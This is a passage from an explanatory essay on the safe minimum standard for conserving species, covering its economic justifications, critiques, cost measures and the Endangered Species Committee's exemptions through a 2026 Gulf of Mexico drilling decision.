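Here k is the yearly cost of holding pollution at the edge, m is the cost of preventing the last unit of pollution, r is the discount rate, d is the rate at which pollution clears naturally, and s is how steeply the yearly risk rises just past the edge. Suppose k = $10 million, m = $2 million, r = 4 percent, d = 6 percent, and each unit of pollution past the edge adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk. The standard is then the best policy if extinction would cost at least $18 million a year. If each unit adds only 0.001 percentage points, the threshold rises to $810 million a year. If the risk starts so gradually that its slope at the edge is zero, no loss is large enough to justify the standard, and the government should accept a little risk.

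The government can set the standard with confidence without knowing A or s exactly, as long as the lowest plausible values of both satisfy the condition. Margolis and Nævdal regard this as Knightian uncertainty, because only a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe is known. They also note the paradox that showing the government should stop at the edge takes less information than finding the best level of pollution when it shouldn't stop there. The same inequality sets a ceiling on cost, because it no longer holds once k is too high. Some natural risk of extinction doesn't change the condition, but complete safety is then impossible, so the standard means adding no further risk.

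A more serious difficulty is that the government may not know where the edge is. Margolis and Nævdal suggest using the lowest level at which it might lie. Their result then holds only if the risk still begins abruptly at that level, and averaging over the possible positions tends to make it begin gradually. If the edge is equally likely to be anywhere in some range, the averaged risk has a slope of zero at the bottom of the range, which is the case where the standard fails. Pannell (2012) makes the same point without the mathematics in *Ecological thresholds, uncertainty and decision making*. He writes that when the threshold is uncertain, "you shouldn't manage as if there is a cliff edge", because the probabilities replace the sudden drop with a gradual slope.

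The answer changes if the fish die out when pollution crosses a fixed but unknown threshold. If pollution has reached today's level without a collapse, holding it there carries no risk, and only a further increase does. Stopping at today's level can then be optimal even though nobody knows where the threshold is. Diekert cites Mitra and Roy, who showed in 2006 that uncertainty about a threshold may lead to a safe minimum standard, and Brozović and Schlenker, who showed in 2011 that it may lead to less precaution, depending on how the cost of control compares with the reduction in risk. Less precaution can make sense because, if the threshold could be almost anywhere, an expensive cut in pollution may reduce the risk very little.

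If ordinary welfare maximization can justify the standard, the standard may not be a separate rule. In *Ulysses Revisited*, Rolfe (1995) doubted that it was. The title refers to Alan Randall's comparison of the standard with the ropes that held Ulysses to the mast while the Sirens sang. Rolfe had objected earlier (1994) that Ulysses knew in advance what the Sirens would do. A society with that much knowledge could justify the ropes by their costs and benefits, but one that adopts the standard because it lacks knowledge should want to stay free to respond to new information, which ropes prevent. The objection is strong against a rule with no exceptions, but weaker against Bishop's version, which allows them.

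Farmer and Randall (1998), in *The Rationality of a Safe Minimum Standard*, address a related charge of inconsistency, that the reasons for using cost-benefit analysis in ordinary cases can't also be reasons for abandoning it when a species is in danger. They reply that society's ranking of outcomes may not be complete enough to settle every case, and that people with many different moral views could support a switch to the standard. Randall, in *Ecological Policies for an Age of Political and Social Fragmentation*, gives a simple version of the underlying model. Each generation inherits a stock of some renewable resource, harvests part of it and leaves the rest to regrow. Each must harvest some minimum amount or suffer extreme deprivation. The standard is the smallest stock that will supply this minimum to every generation, even if regrowth is as poor as possible.

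Suppose in the worst case a stock of 400 grows to 420 by the next generation, and a stock of 600 grows to 660 (invented figures). If each generation needs 20 units, it can leave 400 behind, but if each insists on 60, it has to leave 600. A society that is less willing to make sacrifices therefore needs a higher standard and has to start conserving earlier, while the resource still looks plentiful. Randall contrasts this with American policy on endangered species, which intervenes once the crisis is visible.

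The model gives the standard a clear purpose without comparing the worst cases of different actions. Its conclusion is most secure for resources that people can't live without, such as soil. For a species that people don't need to harvest, such as the condor, Randall suggests that the minimum could stand for competing demands on the land or water the species depends on, but he expects people to find it harder to agree on how much cost is too much.

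## Is the safe minimum standard a middle path between strict precaution and cost-benefit analysis?

Bishop's version of the safe minimum standard looks like a compromise between strict precaution and cost-benefit analysis. A government that follows it protects the species by default and makes anyone who wants to do otherwise justify it, as an advocate of strict precaution would. It also considers the cost of protection, as an economist would. The compromise is useful only if it differs from both approaches, and some economists have doubted that it differs much from cost-benefit analysis.

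### Strict precaution

The precautionary principle is the idea that a government should act against a serious threat before scientists have proved that the threat is real. Seidl and Tisdell date it to the 1970s and note that it has since become a norm in international treaties. Its best-known wording, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, is mild enough that few economists would object to it. It bars governments from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Strong versions demand more. Delegates at a 1994 European conference called Seas at Risk declared that if the worst case is serious enough, even a small doubt about an activity's safety is enough to stop it. That standard would rule out extracting the oil under the condor sanctuary, whatever the oil was worth.

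The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in the early 2000s that a strong precautionary principle forbids everything. A drug regulator who demands five more years of trials protects patients from side effects, but other patients may die waiting for the drug. Approving the drug and delaying it both carry some risk, so the principle rules out both. Sunstein thought the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

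Bishop cited the economist Allen Kneese's argument about nuclear power as an application of the same ideas as the safe minimum standard. Kneese thought that long-lived radioactive waste was rather like an irreversible loss, and that the extra cost of generating electricity from coal was too small to justify the risk. But coal smoke kills people and coal emissions warm the climate, so a strong precautionary principle would rule out both nuclear power and coal. The example is also awkward for the safe minimum standard. Its cost clause makes a government consider what the safer option costs, but this only helps if somebody also counts that option's risks.

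Philosophers have answered Sunstein with narrower versions of the precautionary principle. In 2006 Stephen Gardiner confined it to cases that meet three conditions borrowed from John Rawls. Decision makers must have no reliable probabilities, must care little about the gains they would forgo by being cautious, and must face outcomes they could hardly accept without caution. Gardiner also required the threats to be realistic. The condor case meets the first two conditions reasonably well, since nobody has the probabilities and a rich country can do without the oil. But it is hard to call the loss of one species of vulture unacceptable in Rawls's sense. Gardiner's principle would therefore probably not protect the condor, although it would be firmer than the safe minimum standard in the cases it covers.

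Daniel Steel's 2015 version of the precautionary principle includes a consistency test. If a certain amount of evidence is enough to stop an activity, the same amount must be enough to stop the precaution against it. A government whose standard rules out both coal and nuclear power has to require stronger evidence, or a worse harm, until at least one option passes. It then chooses the least costly option that passes. This is close to Ciriacy-Wantrup's requirement to use the cheapest practice that keeps a resource out of the critical zone.

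The remaining differences are mostly in scope. Seidl and Tisdell note that people apply the precautionary principle to environmental problems of every kind, while the safe minimum standard concerns renewable resources that society could lose for good. They regard a shift in the burden of proof as part of the standard too, so that an oil company would have to show that its drilling was harmless. Critics reply that nobody can prove harmlessness absolutely. Seidl and Tisdell answer that lawyers treat who must prove something separately from how strong the proof must be. A government could ask the company to show that the condors would probably stay, without asking it to remove all doubt.

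### Counting more of the benefits

On the cost-benefit side, Bishop compared the standard with the work of John Krutilla and Anthony Fisher, economists associated with Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington. In their 1975 book *The Economics of Natural Environments*, they warned that agencies' usual cost-benefit studies undercounted the benefits of leaving land alone.

Option value is what people would pay, beyond the benefit they expect to receive, to be sure of having a choice later. Suppose a birdwatcher has an even chance of visiting the condor's range one day, and a visit would be worth $40 to her. Her expected benefit is $20. If she would pay $23 now to guarantee that the birds will still be there, her option value is $3. Option value is a kind of risk premium, and Neumayer (1998) notes in *Preserving natural capital in a world of uncertainty and scarce financial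 resources* that it grows with society's aversion to risk. But Claude Henry showed in 1974 that it can be zero or negative even for someone who dislikes risk. If the birdwatcher travels only in years when her income is high, paying in advance also takes money from her in lean years, so she might offer less than $20.

Quasi-option value is the value of waiting for new information. Kenneth Arrow and Fisher introduced it in 1974, and Henry analyzed it the same year. In the earlier example of oil under a habitat that may hold a cure, the quasi-option value is $26 million. That is the expected gain, not counting the cost of waiting, from letting biologists look for the cure before the government decides whether to drill. If the cure were worth $30 million instead of $300 million, the government would drill whatever the biologists found, so the quasi-option value would be zero.

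Neumayer says that quasi-option value is positive only if society expects new information to favor preservation, or expects to care more about nature in the future. This condition seems too strict. In the example, the biologists will probably find no cure, but waiting is still worthwhile because a cure would matter so much.

Existence value is the satisfaction people get from knowing that something exists, even if they never expect to see or use it. Bishop said he was one of many people who would pay something to know that the blue whale will survive. No market records this willingness to pay.

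Krutilla and Fisher also thought that technical progress favors preservation, an argument that Bishop traces back to Ciriacy-Wantrup. Engineers can find substitutes for oil, and people can't tell what fuel generated their electricity. But engineers can't find a substitute for a wild canyon, because people enjoy the canyon itself. As incomes grow, the canyon should therefore become more valuable relative to the oil. How an analyst should value the condor also depends on whose property it is. If it belongs to the people who want it to survive, the analyst should ask how much compensation they would accept for losing it, which is generally more than they would pay to keep it.

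Krutilla and Fisher advised analysts to check first whether a development would be profitable, since some projects fail even before anyone considers the environment. If it would be, the analyst estimates the measurable benefits of preservation. In Hells Canyon, on the Snake River, these outweighed the benefits of development. If the measured benefits fall short, preservation should still get the benefit of the doubt, because the estimate leaves out option, quasi-option and existence value.

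### How much difference is left?

Bishop restated this advice in terms of the safe minimum standard. If D is the net benefit of development and M is the measurable benefit of preservation, the measurable cost of preservation is D − M. Krutilla and Fisher would preserve the species unless this cost were so large that development would almost certainly be worth more than preservation even with every benefit counted. Bishop put D for the condor at $3 million a year and supposed, for illustration, that D − M was $1 million. Development would then be justified only if the unmeasured benefits of preservation were probably worth less than $1 million a year. Bishop concluded that, in practice, both approaches allow development only when the cost of avoiding extinction is unacceptably large.

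Bishop thought the two approaches still differed about the economist's job. An economist working in Krutilla and Fisher's way looks for the efficient choice, and so has good reason to spend years learning to measure option values. Bishop doubted that such measurements would be much help beyond the next decade or two. He wanted economists to tell society what protection would cost and let society decide. He also wanted them to study larger plans, such as keeping examples of all the world's major ecosystems.

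Rolfe also found that the two approaches can give the same results, but drew a more skeptical conclusion. The cost people will tolerate and the benefits an analyst would record both depend on what people want, so the results tend to move together. If people care more about condors, both the measured benefits of saving them and the cost people will accept rise. On this view, the standard is useful mainly because careful studies are expensive. An agency can't commission one for every road and oil well, but it can use a threat of extinction to decide when one is worth the cost.

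If Bishop and Rolfe are both right, the standard still picks out cases for closer study and keeps the species protected when the study is inconclusive. This default protection could decide many cases, because many of the benefits are hard to measure. But the standard would then be a rule about evidence within cost-benefit analysis, and a government with complete information would not need it.

Suppose we could measure every benefit of the condor, and the total was $2.7 million a year, against $3 million for development. A defender of the standard who still refused to drill would need a reason other than ignorance of the condor's value. Randall and Farmer wanted to refuse such trades. In a passage that Bishop and Scott quote, they objected to counting it as a gain when society gives up 90 cents' worth of biodiversity for a dollar's worth of ground beef.

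Safety law has a similar dispute. Keating (2018), in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*, distinguishes safe, feasible and cost-justified levels of precaution. Under the feasibility standard, a firm has to reduce a risk as far as it can without ending the activity that causes it. The legal scholars Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner object that no theory of duties or of welfare explains why anyone should stop at that point. Keating defends the standard by arguing that avoiding harm takes priority over providing benefits. Defenders of the safe minimum standard need a comparable justification, and they have looked for it in what the present generation owes to later ones.

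### What later generations are owed

Extinction leaves later generations to bear most of the uncertainty, while the present generation bears at least the initial cost of preventing it. Randall and Farmer argued in 1995 that adherents of three major schools of ethics would each support a constraint on the present generation's choices. Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, might usually accept cost-benefit analysis but want a limit where a mistake could be disastrous. Kantians, who start from duties, could include a duty not to ruin the conditions later people depend on. Contractarians ask what rules people would agree to, and people who didn't know which generation they would belong to might well insist on some limit.

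This agreement lets people vote for the same law without settling their philosophical differences, but it is less useful in hard cases, because each school supports the constraint for a different reason and may want to relax it at a different point. Consequentialists would have trouble defending the condor once they knew that losing it would bring the better result. Kantians could still defend it then, though they would need to explain why the duty extends to a bird nobody depends on.

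Bishop and Scott's own argument comes from the law of trusts, which Scott explored in a separate article. People often describe themselves as trustees of the earth's resources for later generations, and American courts have had more than a century to work out what a trustee must do. A trustee must be more careful with other people's property than a business owner is with their own. In 1950 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court named "the preservation of the assets of the trust" as the primary duty. Bishop and Scott infer that a generation acting as trustee should put conserving what it holds ahead of maximizing growth.

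The analogy has weakened since that decision. Most American states have adopted the Uniform Prudent Investor Act of 1994, under which courts judge a trustee's investments as a whole. A trustee may hold risky assets and sell one asset to buy another. By that standard, a government could let a species go extinct as long as it left future generations enough other assets, such as schools and machinery. Trustees must also consider whether an asset has special value to the beneficiaries. That helps the case for protecting the condor, but someone still has to show that the condor has such value.

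Norton and Toman (1997), in *Sustainability*, suggested dividing environmental decisions into two tiers as a starting point for economists and ecologists who disagree about how to value the environment. The underlying issue is whether other kinds of wealth can make up for an environmental loss. Toman had already set out the reasoning in *Economics and "Sustainability"* (1994), which classified environmental effects by how costly and how hard to reverse they are. Markets and cost-benefit analysis can deal with effects that are reversible and not costly. If an effect is costly but reversible, society should ensure that later generations are compensated. If it is irreversible but not costly, later generations can presumably absorb it. For effects that are both costly and irreversible, society should set limits in advance, rather like constitutional provisions, and anyone who wants to exceed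 a limit should face a heavier burden of proof.

Toman gave irreversibility its own scale instead of adding it to the cost, because pricing every irreversible loss assumes that compensation is always possible and always ethical, and people disagree about that. He left the boundary between the tiers fuzzy, and expected ecologists to want special protection against more irreversible losses than economists would.

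Toman had very large losses in mind, such as a rise of five degrees in global temperature or the loss of half the world's tropical forest. Mavrommati (2016) later made a proposal on a similar scale, using planetary boundaries as an example of ecological thresholds that economists could build into their decisions. The condor's extinction would also be irreversible, but as far as anyone can tell the economic loss would be small, so Toman's classification might leave the bird to ordinary trade-offs. A country could then lose one species after another without facing a decision large enough for special treatment. Ciriacy-Wantrup worried about this kind of accumulation.

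Scholars also disagree about how firm the division is. Seidl and Tisdell describe a strict separation, in which everyday economic choices can never override the limits. Bishop and Scott read Norton and Toman as allowing society to decide against the safe minimum standard even in the most serious cases, but only through public policy, not the market. Bishop and Scott's reading is closer to Toman's article, where society can change a limit if it judges the cost excessive.

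Bishop and Scott's least demanding proposal is to treat the standard as a "soft constraint". An economist finds the best plan for a region without any protection for the species, then the best plan that keeps it safe. If the plans are worth $53 million and $50 million (invented figures), full protection costs $3 million. Economists have no formula for trading fairness against efficiency, but they can report this cost to the people who have to choose. Bishop and Scott thought their mainstream colleagues could hardly object, and they were probably right, because a soft constraint doesn't commit anyone to accepting the cost. For the same reason, it can't give the standard the independent justification it needs to be more than a part of cost-benefit analysis.

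### The mainstream objections

Bishop and Scott found little published criticism of the standard, because most environmental economists ignored it. They pieced the objections together partly from conversations. Besides the dispute over doing without probabilities, critics objected that the standard was inefficient regulation, that economists should leave fairness to others, and that the feared losses were not plausible.

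The complaint about regulation rests largely on the word "standard". Economists dislike rules that force every factory to install the same equipment, because a tax or a market in permits usually achieves the same reduction more cheaply. Bishop and Scott reply that the safe minimum standard is a target, like a ceiling on a continent's sulfur emissions, and that governments can use taxes or permits to meet it. They thought Ciriacy-Wantrup might have saved his followers some trouble by calling it the safe minimum *state* of conservation. Their reply answers the objection, although endangered species laws rely heavily on bans.

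The objection about fairness is more serious. If economies keep growing, later generations will be richer than this one, so asking people today to sacrifice for them takes from the poorer to give to the richer. Bishop and Scott answer that gross domestic product overstates progress, since it includes spending on prisons and pollution cleanup and leaves out damage to nature. They also say that nobody knows how long growth will last. They don't claim that growth will stop, and neither reply shows that it will. But the objection also assumes that wealth can replace whatever is lost, and a richer society can't buy back an extinct species.

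The doubt with the best quantitative support is whether the losses would be large. Simpson, Sedjo and Reid (1996), in *Valuing biodiversity for use in pharmaceutical research*, found that even an upper limit on the value of one more species to drug research was modest. *Biodiversity Prospecting*, in the magazine *Resources*, explains that this value is modest because, with millions of species to search, the sources of a useful compound are either so common that one more is redundant or so rare that researchers are unlikely to find them.

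That work measured the value to drug companies. Simpson and Craft (1996), in *The Social Value of Using Biodiversity in New Pharmaceutical Product Research*, added the benefit to patients. They imagined consumers spread around a circle, with each new drug landing at a random point and serving the people nearest to it. The more drugs there are, the less a new one adds. With the symbols simplified, the value of one more species is

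v = (5 − 12t)/12 × P/N

where P is the present value of the drug industry's profits before research costs, N is the number of species, and t is research spending as a share of P. They took P to be $4 trillion, N to be 10 million and t to be about one third, which is how they reached their figure of $33,000.

The result is very sensitive to t. Simpson and Craft estimated total research costs at $1.5 trillion, which is 37.5 percent of P. Using 37.5 percent instead of one third cuts the value of a species to about $17,000, and using 42 percent cuts it to almost nothing. They admitted that their estimates were very rough.

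Bishop and Scott correctly report Simpson and Craft's estimate that losing a quarter of all species would cost 0.01 percent of world product, but the figure is easy to misread. The estimate is based on a single present value of $111 billion, or about 0.4 percent of one year's world product, which was then around $25 trillion. Spreading that sum over all future years at 3 percent interest gives about $3.3 billion a year, which is the 0.01 percent. Simpson and Craft compared this yearly loss with the cost of stabilizing greenhouse gas emissions, which they took to be between 0.8 and 2.2 percent of world product, and concluded that drug research alone could not justify the expense. They added that people should examine the many other reasons to value biodiversity before reaching a final verdict on climate policy.

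Besides pointing out what the estimate omits, Bishop and Scott objected to measuring losses against world product. An earthquake can destroy a city with little effect on the rest of the world, and governments rightly spent a great deal on fighting AIDS even though it had little effect on national output in the United States and Europe. This is a fair point about who bears a loss, but it doesn't make the loss any larger. The estimate is still strong evidence against defending an obscure species mainly as a possible source of drugs.

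One more species can be worth little even if all species together are worth an enormous amount. Simpson and Craft compared their result to the old puzzle about diamonds and water, in which water is cheap only because there is so much of it. Neumayer cites an estimate by Robert Costanza and colleagues that the world's ecosystems provide services worth $16 trillion to $54 trillion a year. If Simpson and Craft's formula still holds for much larger losses, losing nine tenths of all species would cost about $3 trillion in lost drugs, which is 27 times the cost of losing a quarter, for fewer than four times as many species. These numbers support a limit on the total number of extinctions much better than they support protecting every species.

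## When is the cost too high, and who decides?

Bishop put the cost of protecting the condor at about $3 million a year. In his 1977 paper, he noted that this was perhaps 1 percent of what Americans spent on chewing gum, and about the same share of their spending on cat litter. Divided among some 220 million Americans, it was less than a cent and a half each. Almost anyone would call that tolerable, but the cost clause also needs an upper limit that someone has to set.

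### What the $3 million counted

Most of the $3 million was the yearly benefit society gave up by not drilling for oil in the condor's main nesting area. The rest came from leaving water, minerals and some land undeveloped. Bishop left out direct spending on research, management and artificial feeding because he subtracted it from the benefits of preservation instead. In his 1972 paper, he had expected these direct costs to be far smaller than the value of the forgone development.

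He thought $3 million was probably too high, because he had assumed oil would stay at about $10 a barrel. Suppose a barrel costs $6 to produce, so selling it today earns $4, and the interest rate is 5 percent (the production cost and interest rate are invented). Society could invest the $4 and have $4.20 in a year. Leaving the barrel in the ground for that year costs 20 cents if the price stays at $10, but nothing if the price rises to $10.20, because the barrel will then earn $4.20.

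Another economist, Paul O'Connell, asked what it would cost to save all the other species. At the time, the federal government listed 188 American animals as threatened. Protecting them at $3 million each would have cost $564 million a year. Adding the 2,000 American plants that the Smithsonian believed were in danger would have brought the total above $6.5 billion. Bishop replied that the condor was unusual because it nested where there might be oil, and that most species should cost much less.

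In 1970, Ciriacy-Wantrup and William Phillips found that securing the tule elk, a Californian subspecies that was down to 250 to 300 animals, would cost little compared with the largest possible loss (Rogers and Sinden 1993, *The Safe Minimum Standard for Environmental Choices*). But a government that judges each species separately can accept hundreds of tolerable costs without ever asking whether the total is tolerable.

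Bishop left the decision about the condor to society because he saw it as a question of fairness between generations, and economists have no special authority on how much the present generation should give up for later ones. But he also gave his own opinion that $3 million was clearly not a large sacrifice. The chewing-gum comparison helps readers grasp the figure, but almost any public expense looks small next to what a whole country spends on sweets.

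Even with the oil companies kept out, the wild condor population kept falling. In 1987 biologists captured the last free-flying bird, which left 27 condors in the world, all in captivity. Zoos in Los Angeles and San Diego bred them, and in 1992 biologists began releasing young birds in the Sespe sanctuary. There are now more than 500 condors, over half of them in the wild. Lead poisoning, which condors get from bullet fragments in the carcasses they eat, has been a leading cause of death among the released birds.

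The recovery supports Bishop's view that the species was worth protecting, but his cost estimate was incomplete. It left out captive breeding and the ammunition hunters use, and the condor's survival came to depend on both. An estimate of what protection costs covers only one plan, and that plan may be insufficient.

### Gross cost or net cost?

The $3 million is a gross cost, the full value of the forgone development. Bishop's measure of social cost also subtracts the measurable benefits of preservation, but he didn't estimate them because $3 million was already acceptable and the net cost had to be lower. When the gross cost is too high to accept, the analyst still has to work out the net cost before concluding that protection is too expensive.

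Other writers on the standard have often treated the gross figure as the cost itself. Crowards (1998), in *Safe Minimum Standards*, argued that this practice departs from the original concept and may justify only the largest projects, which are possibly also the most damaging. Take two projects, and suppose society will tolerate a cost of up to $50 million a year (all figures are invented, in millions of dollars a year):

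| Project | Benefit of development | Expected benefit of preservation | Gross cost of preservation | Net cost of preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marina | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Mine | 200 | 197 | 200 | 3 |

A government that looks at gross cost blocks the marina but approves the mine, although the mine does nearly 200 times as much damage and adds less to society's wealth. If it looked at net cost, it would block both. Using gross cost also gives developers a reason to combine small projects into one large one, since the cost of blocking the package may exceed the limit even if the cost of blocking each part would not.

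Crowards therefore proposed subtracting the expected benefits of preservation from the benefits of development, and setting the standard aside only if the remainder is unacceptable. In symbols, if D is the benefit of development, E the expected benefit of preservation and T the largest cost society will tolerate, the government preserves the species when

D − E ≤ T

If D − E is negative, ordinary cost-benefit analysis already favors preservation. The standard changes the decision only when D − E lies between zero and T, so T is the most society will pay beyond the benefits its economists expect. It might pay this extra amount because the economists have left something out, or because it believes it owes something to later generations.

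The drawback is having to estimate E, which defenders of the standard had hoped to avoid. The estimate requires both the probabilities and the values that were missing for the condor. Bishop's definition is easier to apply because it subtracts only the benefits that economists can measure. If the mine would poison a fishery and a city's water supply, most of the 197 has a market price, and subtracting that part is enough to bring the net cost under the limit. For a species with no known use, the measurable benefits may be close to zero, in which case the net cost is nearly the same as the gross cost.

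### Who bears the cost?

A national total can hide a heavy burden on a few people. Rogers and Sinden studied such a case in New South Wales, Australia, where loggers wanted 561 hectares of old-growth forest at Chaelundi. The forest was home to 3 plant and 15 animal species that were rare or threatened. It also had some of the last good stands of tallowwood, a hardwood that provided much of the profit of the district's three sawmills. Leaving the forest unlogged would immediately reduce the sawmills' profit by about $900,000 and eliminate four forestry jobs in the region.

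Rogers and Sinden wanted to find out what cost people would consider unacceptably large. They questioned 50 residents of Dorrigo, the timber town that depended on the forest, and 160 residents of Armidale, a larger town about 200 kilometers away. Half of the Armidale group received a version of the questionnaire that described the same loss of species but added that the species also lived elsewhere, for example in national parks. Respondents were asked whether losing the species or losing the income was the greater loss. Rogers and Sinden then repeated the question with larger and larger losses of income, ending with an infinite amount.

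| Response | Armidale | Armidale, told the species live elsewhere | Dorrigo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing the species is worse than losing $900,000 and 4 jobs | 95% | 86% | 58% |
| It is worse than losing $2 million | 95% | 75% | 56% |
| It is worse than losing any amount of income | 51% | 22% | 32% |
| No loss of species is acceptable | 68% | 81% | 54% |

Even in Dorrigo, where 52 percent of respondents were directly involved in the timber industry, a small majority put the species first. Rogers and Sinden concluded that the community as a whole wanted to err on the side of caution and would make significant sacrifices to do so.

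The answers are weaker evidence about how much people would actually give up. Nobody had to pay anything, and the sums soon became unrealistic. Forestry supported about $19 million of production a year in the whole region, so a loss of $100 million from 561 hectares was hardly possible. Rogers and Sinden suspected that people who chose an infinite loss were asking for better ways to manage the forest, rather than offering to accept unlimited losses. The bottom row is also odd, because people who had heard that the species lived elsewhere were less willing to give up income for them, yet more of them insisted on losing no species at all. Rogers and Sinden read this as caution, but with only 80 people in each group it may also be noise or confusion about the question.

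The survey's wording also does not match the cost clause. The clause depends on whether a cost is intolerable, but respondents judged which of two losses was greater. Someone might think the income matters more than the species and still find losing the income bearable. The survey was therefore closer to a poll on an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits.

Ninety-five percent of people in Armidale would give up $2 million of regional income, compared with 56 percent in Dorrigo, where residents would lose much of that income from their own wages and businesses. "Society" in Bishop's formula could mean the town, the state or the country, and whether the cost is too high may depend on which of them decides.

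But an unfair burden is usually a reason to spread the cost more fairly, not to let the species die out. New South Wales had about six million residents, who could have replaced the $900,000 for 15 cents each. Ciriacy-Wantrup had suggested something similar for farmers whom conservation rules would hurt. However, compensation has to reach the people who lose their jobs. If a government only promises it, they have good reason to call the cost intolerable.

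### Making exceptions hard to get

Even if nobody can say in advance what cost is too high, a society can decide how hard it should be to grant an exception. Randall proposed that a society should abandon the standard only through an extraordinary decision process, separate from agencies' routine choices about land and water.

Irreversibility gives a good reason for this. A developer who loses can apply again next year, but a species has to survive every application. Suppose developers apply 50 times over the decades to build on the last habitat of some species, and the agency in charge approves 5 percent of such applications (again, invented figures). The chance that the species survives them all is

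0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08

If a more demanding process approves only 0.5 percent, the chance is

0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78

A process that looks strict in any single case can still be too lenient in the long run. A stricter process, however, will also turn down some projects that deserve approval.

### The Endangered Species Act

American law has had a procedure much like this since 1978. The Endangered Species Act of 1973 originally contained no general exception for cost. Section 7 required federal agencies to make sure that nothing they did, paid for or licensed would jeopardize the survival of a listed species. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, was then building the Tellico Dam on the Little Tennessee River. A zoologist had just found the snail darter, a fish about three inches long, in the stretch that the dam would flood.

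In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court voted six to three to stop the Tellico Dam, although it was nearly complete and Congress had spent more than $100 million on it. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress had meant to halt extinctions "whatever the cost", and that a court could hardly weigh a fixed sum against a value that Congress had called "incalculable". In effect, the Court read the Endangered Species Act as a safe minimum standard with no exception for high costs.

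In the same year that Bishop published his exception for unacceptably large costs, Congress created the Endangered Species Committee, soon nicknamed the "God Squad", to decide on exemptions from the Endangered Species Act. Its members are the secretaries of agriculture, the interior and the army, the heads of the Environmental Protection Agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and the Council of Economic Advisers, and one person from each affected state. An exemption needs at least five votes.

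The Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026) sets out what the committee has to find before it grants an ordinary exemption:

- There is no reasonable and prudent alternative to the project.
- The project's benefits outweigh those of alternative courses of action. The statute says "clearly outweigh", and it compares the project only with alternatives that would conserve the species.
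- The project matters to a region or to the nation.
- The applicant has followed the rules and acted in good faith.

The committee also has to require reasonable measures to limit the harm.

The statute's cost test is easier to meet than Bishop's. Suppose a dam would bring benefits of $10 million a year, the undammed river is worth $6 million a year to farmers and anglers, and no other site will do. Losing $4 million a year would not be intolerable for a country the size of the United States, so Bishop's formula would protect the fish. Under the statute, the committee could decide that $10 million clearly outweighs $6 million. The law is strict mainly because an applicant must first show that no reasonable alternative exists and then win five votes.

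### Tellico, Grayrocks and the spotted owl

In January 1979 the committee unanimously refused to exempt Tellico. Charles Schultze, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers, said that although the dam was 95 percent complete, its benefits wouldn't cover the cost of finishing it. The same day, the committee exempted the Grayrocks Dam in Wyoming, which threatened the whooping crane by taking water from its habitat downstream in Nebraska. The exemption depended on limits on water use and a $7.5 million fund to maintain the habitat, both of which the parties had already negotiated.

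The committee did not have to decide what cost would be too high in either case, because Tellico was a poor investment even ignoring the fish, and Grayrocks could go ahead with protection for the cranes. Congress overrode the Tellico decision that September by ordering the dam's completion in a spending bill, and the reservoir began to fill in November. The snail darter survived in another river, where biologists had moved some of the fish, and in other populations they found later. The government took it off the list in 2022.

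The 1992 case was harder. The Bureau of Land Management wanted to hold 44 timber sales in Oregon that government biologists thought would jeopardize the northern spotted owl. After weeks of testimony, the committee voted five to two, the smallest majority the law allows, to exempt 13 of the sales. Environmental groups alleged that the White House had privately put pressure on members. In 1993 a federal appeals court ruled that such contacts would be illegal and ordered an inquiry, and the bureau withdrew its request under a new president.

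The allegation points to a weakness in the committee's design. Six of its members serve in the president's administration, so a president who controls five of them can obtain an exemption without persuading anyone outside the executive branch.

### The Gulf exemption of 2026

In January 2025 President Donald Trump declared an energy emergency and ordered the committee to meet at least every quarter. It didn't meet until March 31, 2026, which was its first meeting in 34 years. The meeting took less than half an hour, according to the Florida public radio station WUSF (2026), whereas earlier cases had included months of public hearings. The committee voted unanimously to exempt all oil and gas activities under the federal offshore program in the Gulf of Mexico.

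It did so under a clause that nobody had used before. The committee "shall grant" an exemption if the secretary of defense finds it necessary for national security. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had made this finding on March 13, two weeks into the war with Iran. The committee concluded that the usual application requirements and standards don't apply in such a case, according to its order, reproduced in the Federal Register's *Endangered Species Committee* (2026). It therefore did not ask whether there was a reasonable alternative or compare benefits. The Congressional Research Service considers the statute unclear on whether the committee may skip those steps.

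The exemption could seriously harm Rice's whale, of which about 51 remain. In 2025 the National Marine Fisheries Service found that oil and gas activities could jeopardize the species' survival without precautions, particularly against collisions with ships. The order keeps the offshore program's existing protective measures but frees the agencies from the duty to avoid jeopardizing the species. It covers existing leases and new ones issued through 2029, and a lease can last 40 years.

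Hegseth argued that lawsuits over endangered species threatened to halt production, which would weaken the armed forces and benefit Iran and Russia. He did not argue that protecting whales had cost too much. His concern had some basis. In August 2024 a federal court had struck down the government's analysis of how drilling affects protected species, and the industry warned that a gap before the next one could "halt or seriously slow" all operations in the Gulf. But the government finished a new analysis in May 2025, and no gap occurred.

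Earthjustice's *Gulf Environmental Groups Sue Trump Administration* adds that the Act has never led the government to deny an oil or gas permit, and that drillers had recently told a court that the existing protections weren't disrupting their work. Earthjustice represents groups suing to overturn the exemption, so it has an interest in showing that the protections cost little. Even so, the drillers' own statement to the court is hard to reconcile with an intolerable cost.

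Crowards's objection to gross costs applies here. The Gulf produces about 2 million barrels of oil a day, according to the Journal of Petroleum Technology's *Trump Administration Exempts Gulf of Mexico Drilling From Endangered Species Protections*. At an assumed price of $80 a barrel, that is worth about $58 billion a year, and if protecting the whale meant losing all of it, many people would call the cost intolerable. Bishop's method would count only what companies lose by following the rules the whale needs, such as slowing ships down, plus a fair allowance for the risk that a court halts drilling. The committee never had to estimate that smaller amount, because it considered the whole offshore program at once and applied none of the usual standards.

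Opponents have challenged the exemption in several courts. The Center for Biological Diversity argues that litigation "is not a rational basis" for invoking national security, since the same reasoning would apply to any lawsuit (Bloomberg Law, *Group Asks Court to Reverse ‘God Squad’ Exemption for Gulf Oil*, 2026). On June 25, 2026, a federal court dismissed an older suit over the 2025 analysis because the exemption had left nothing to decide. A week later, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) wrote that it was uncertain when the challenges to the exemption itself would be resolved.

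### Is "intolerable" too vague?

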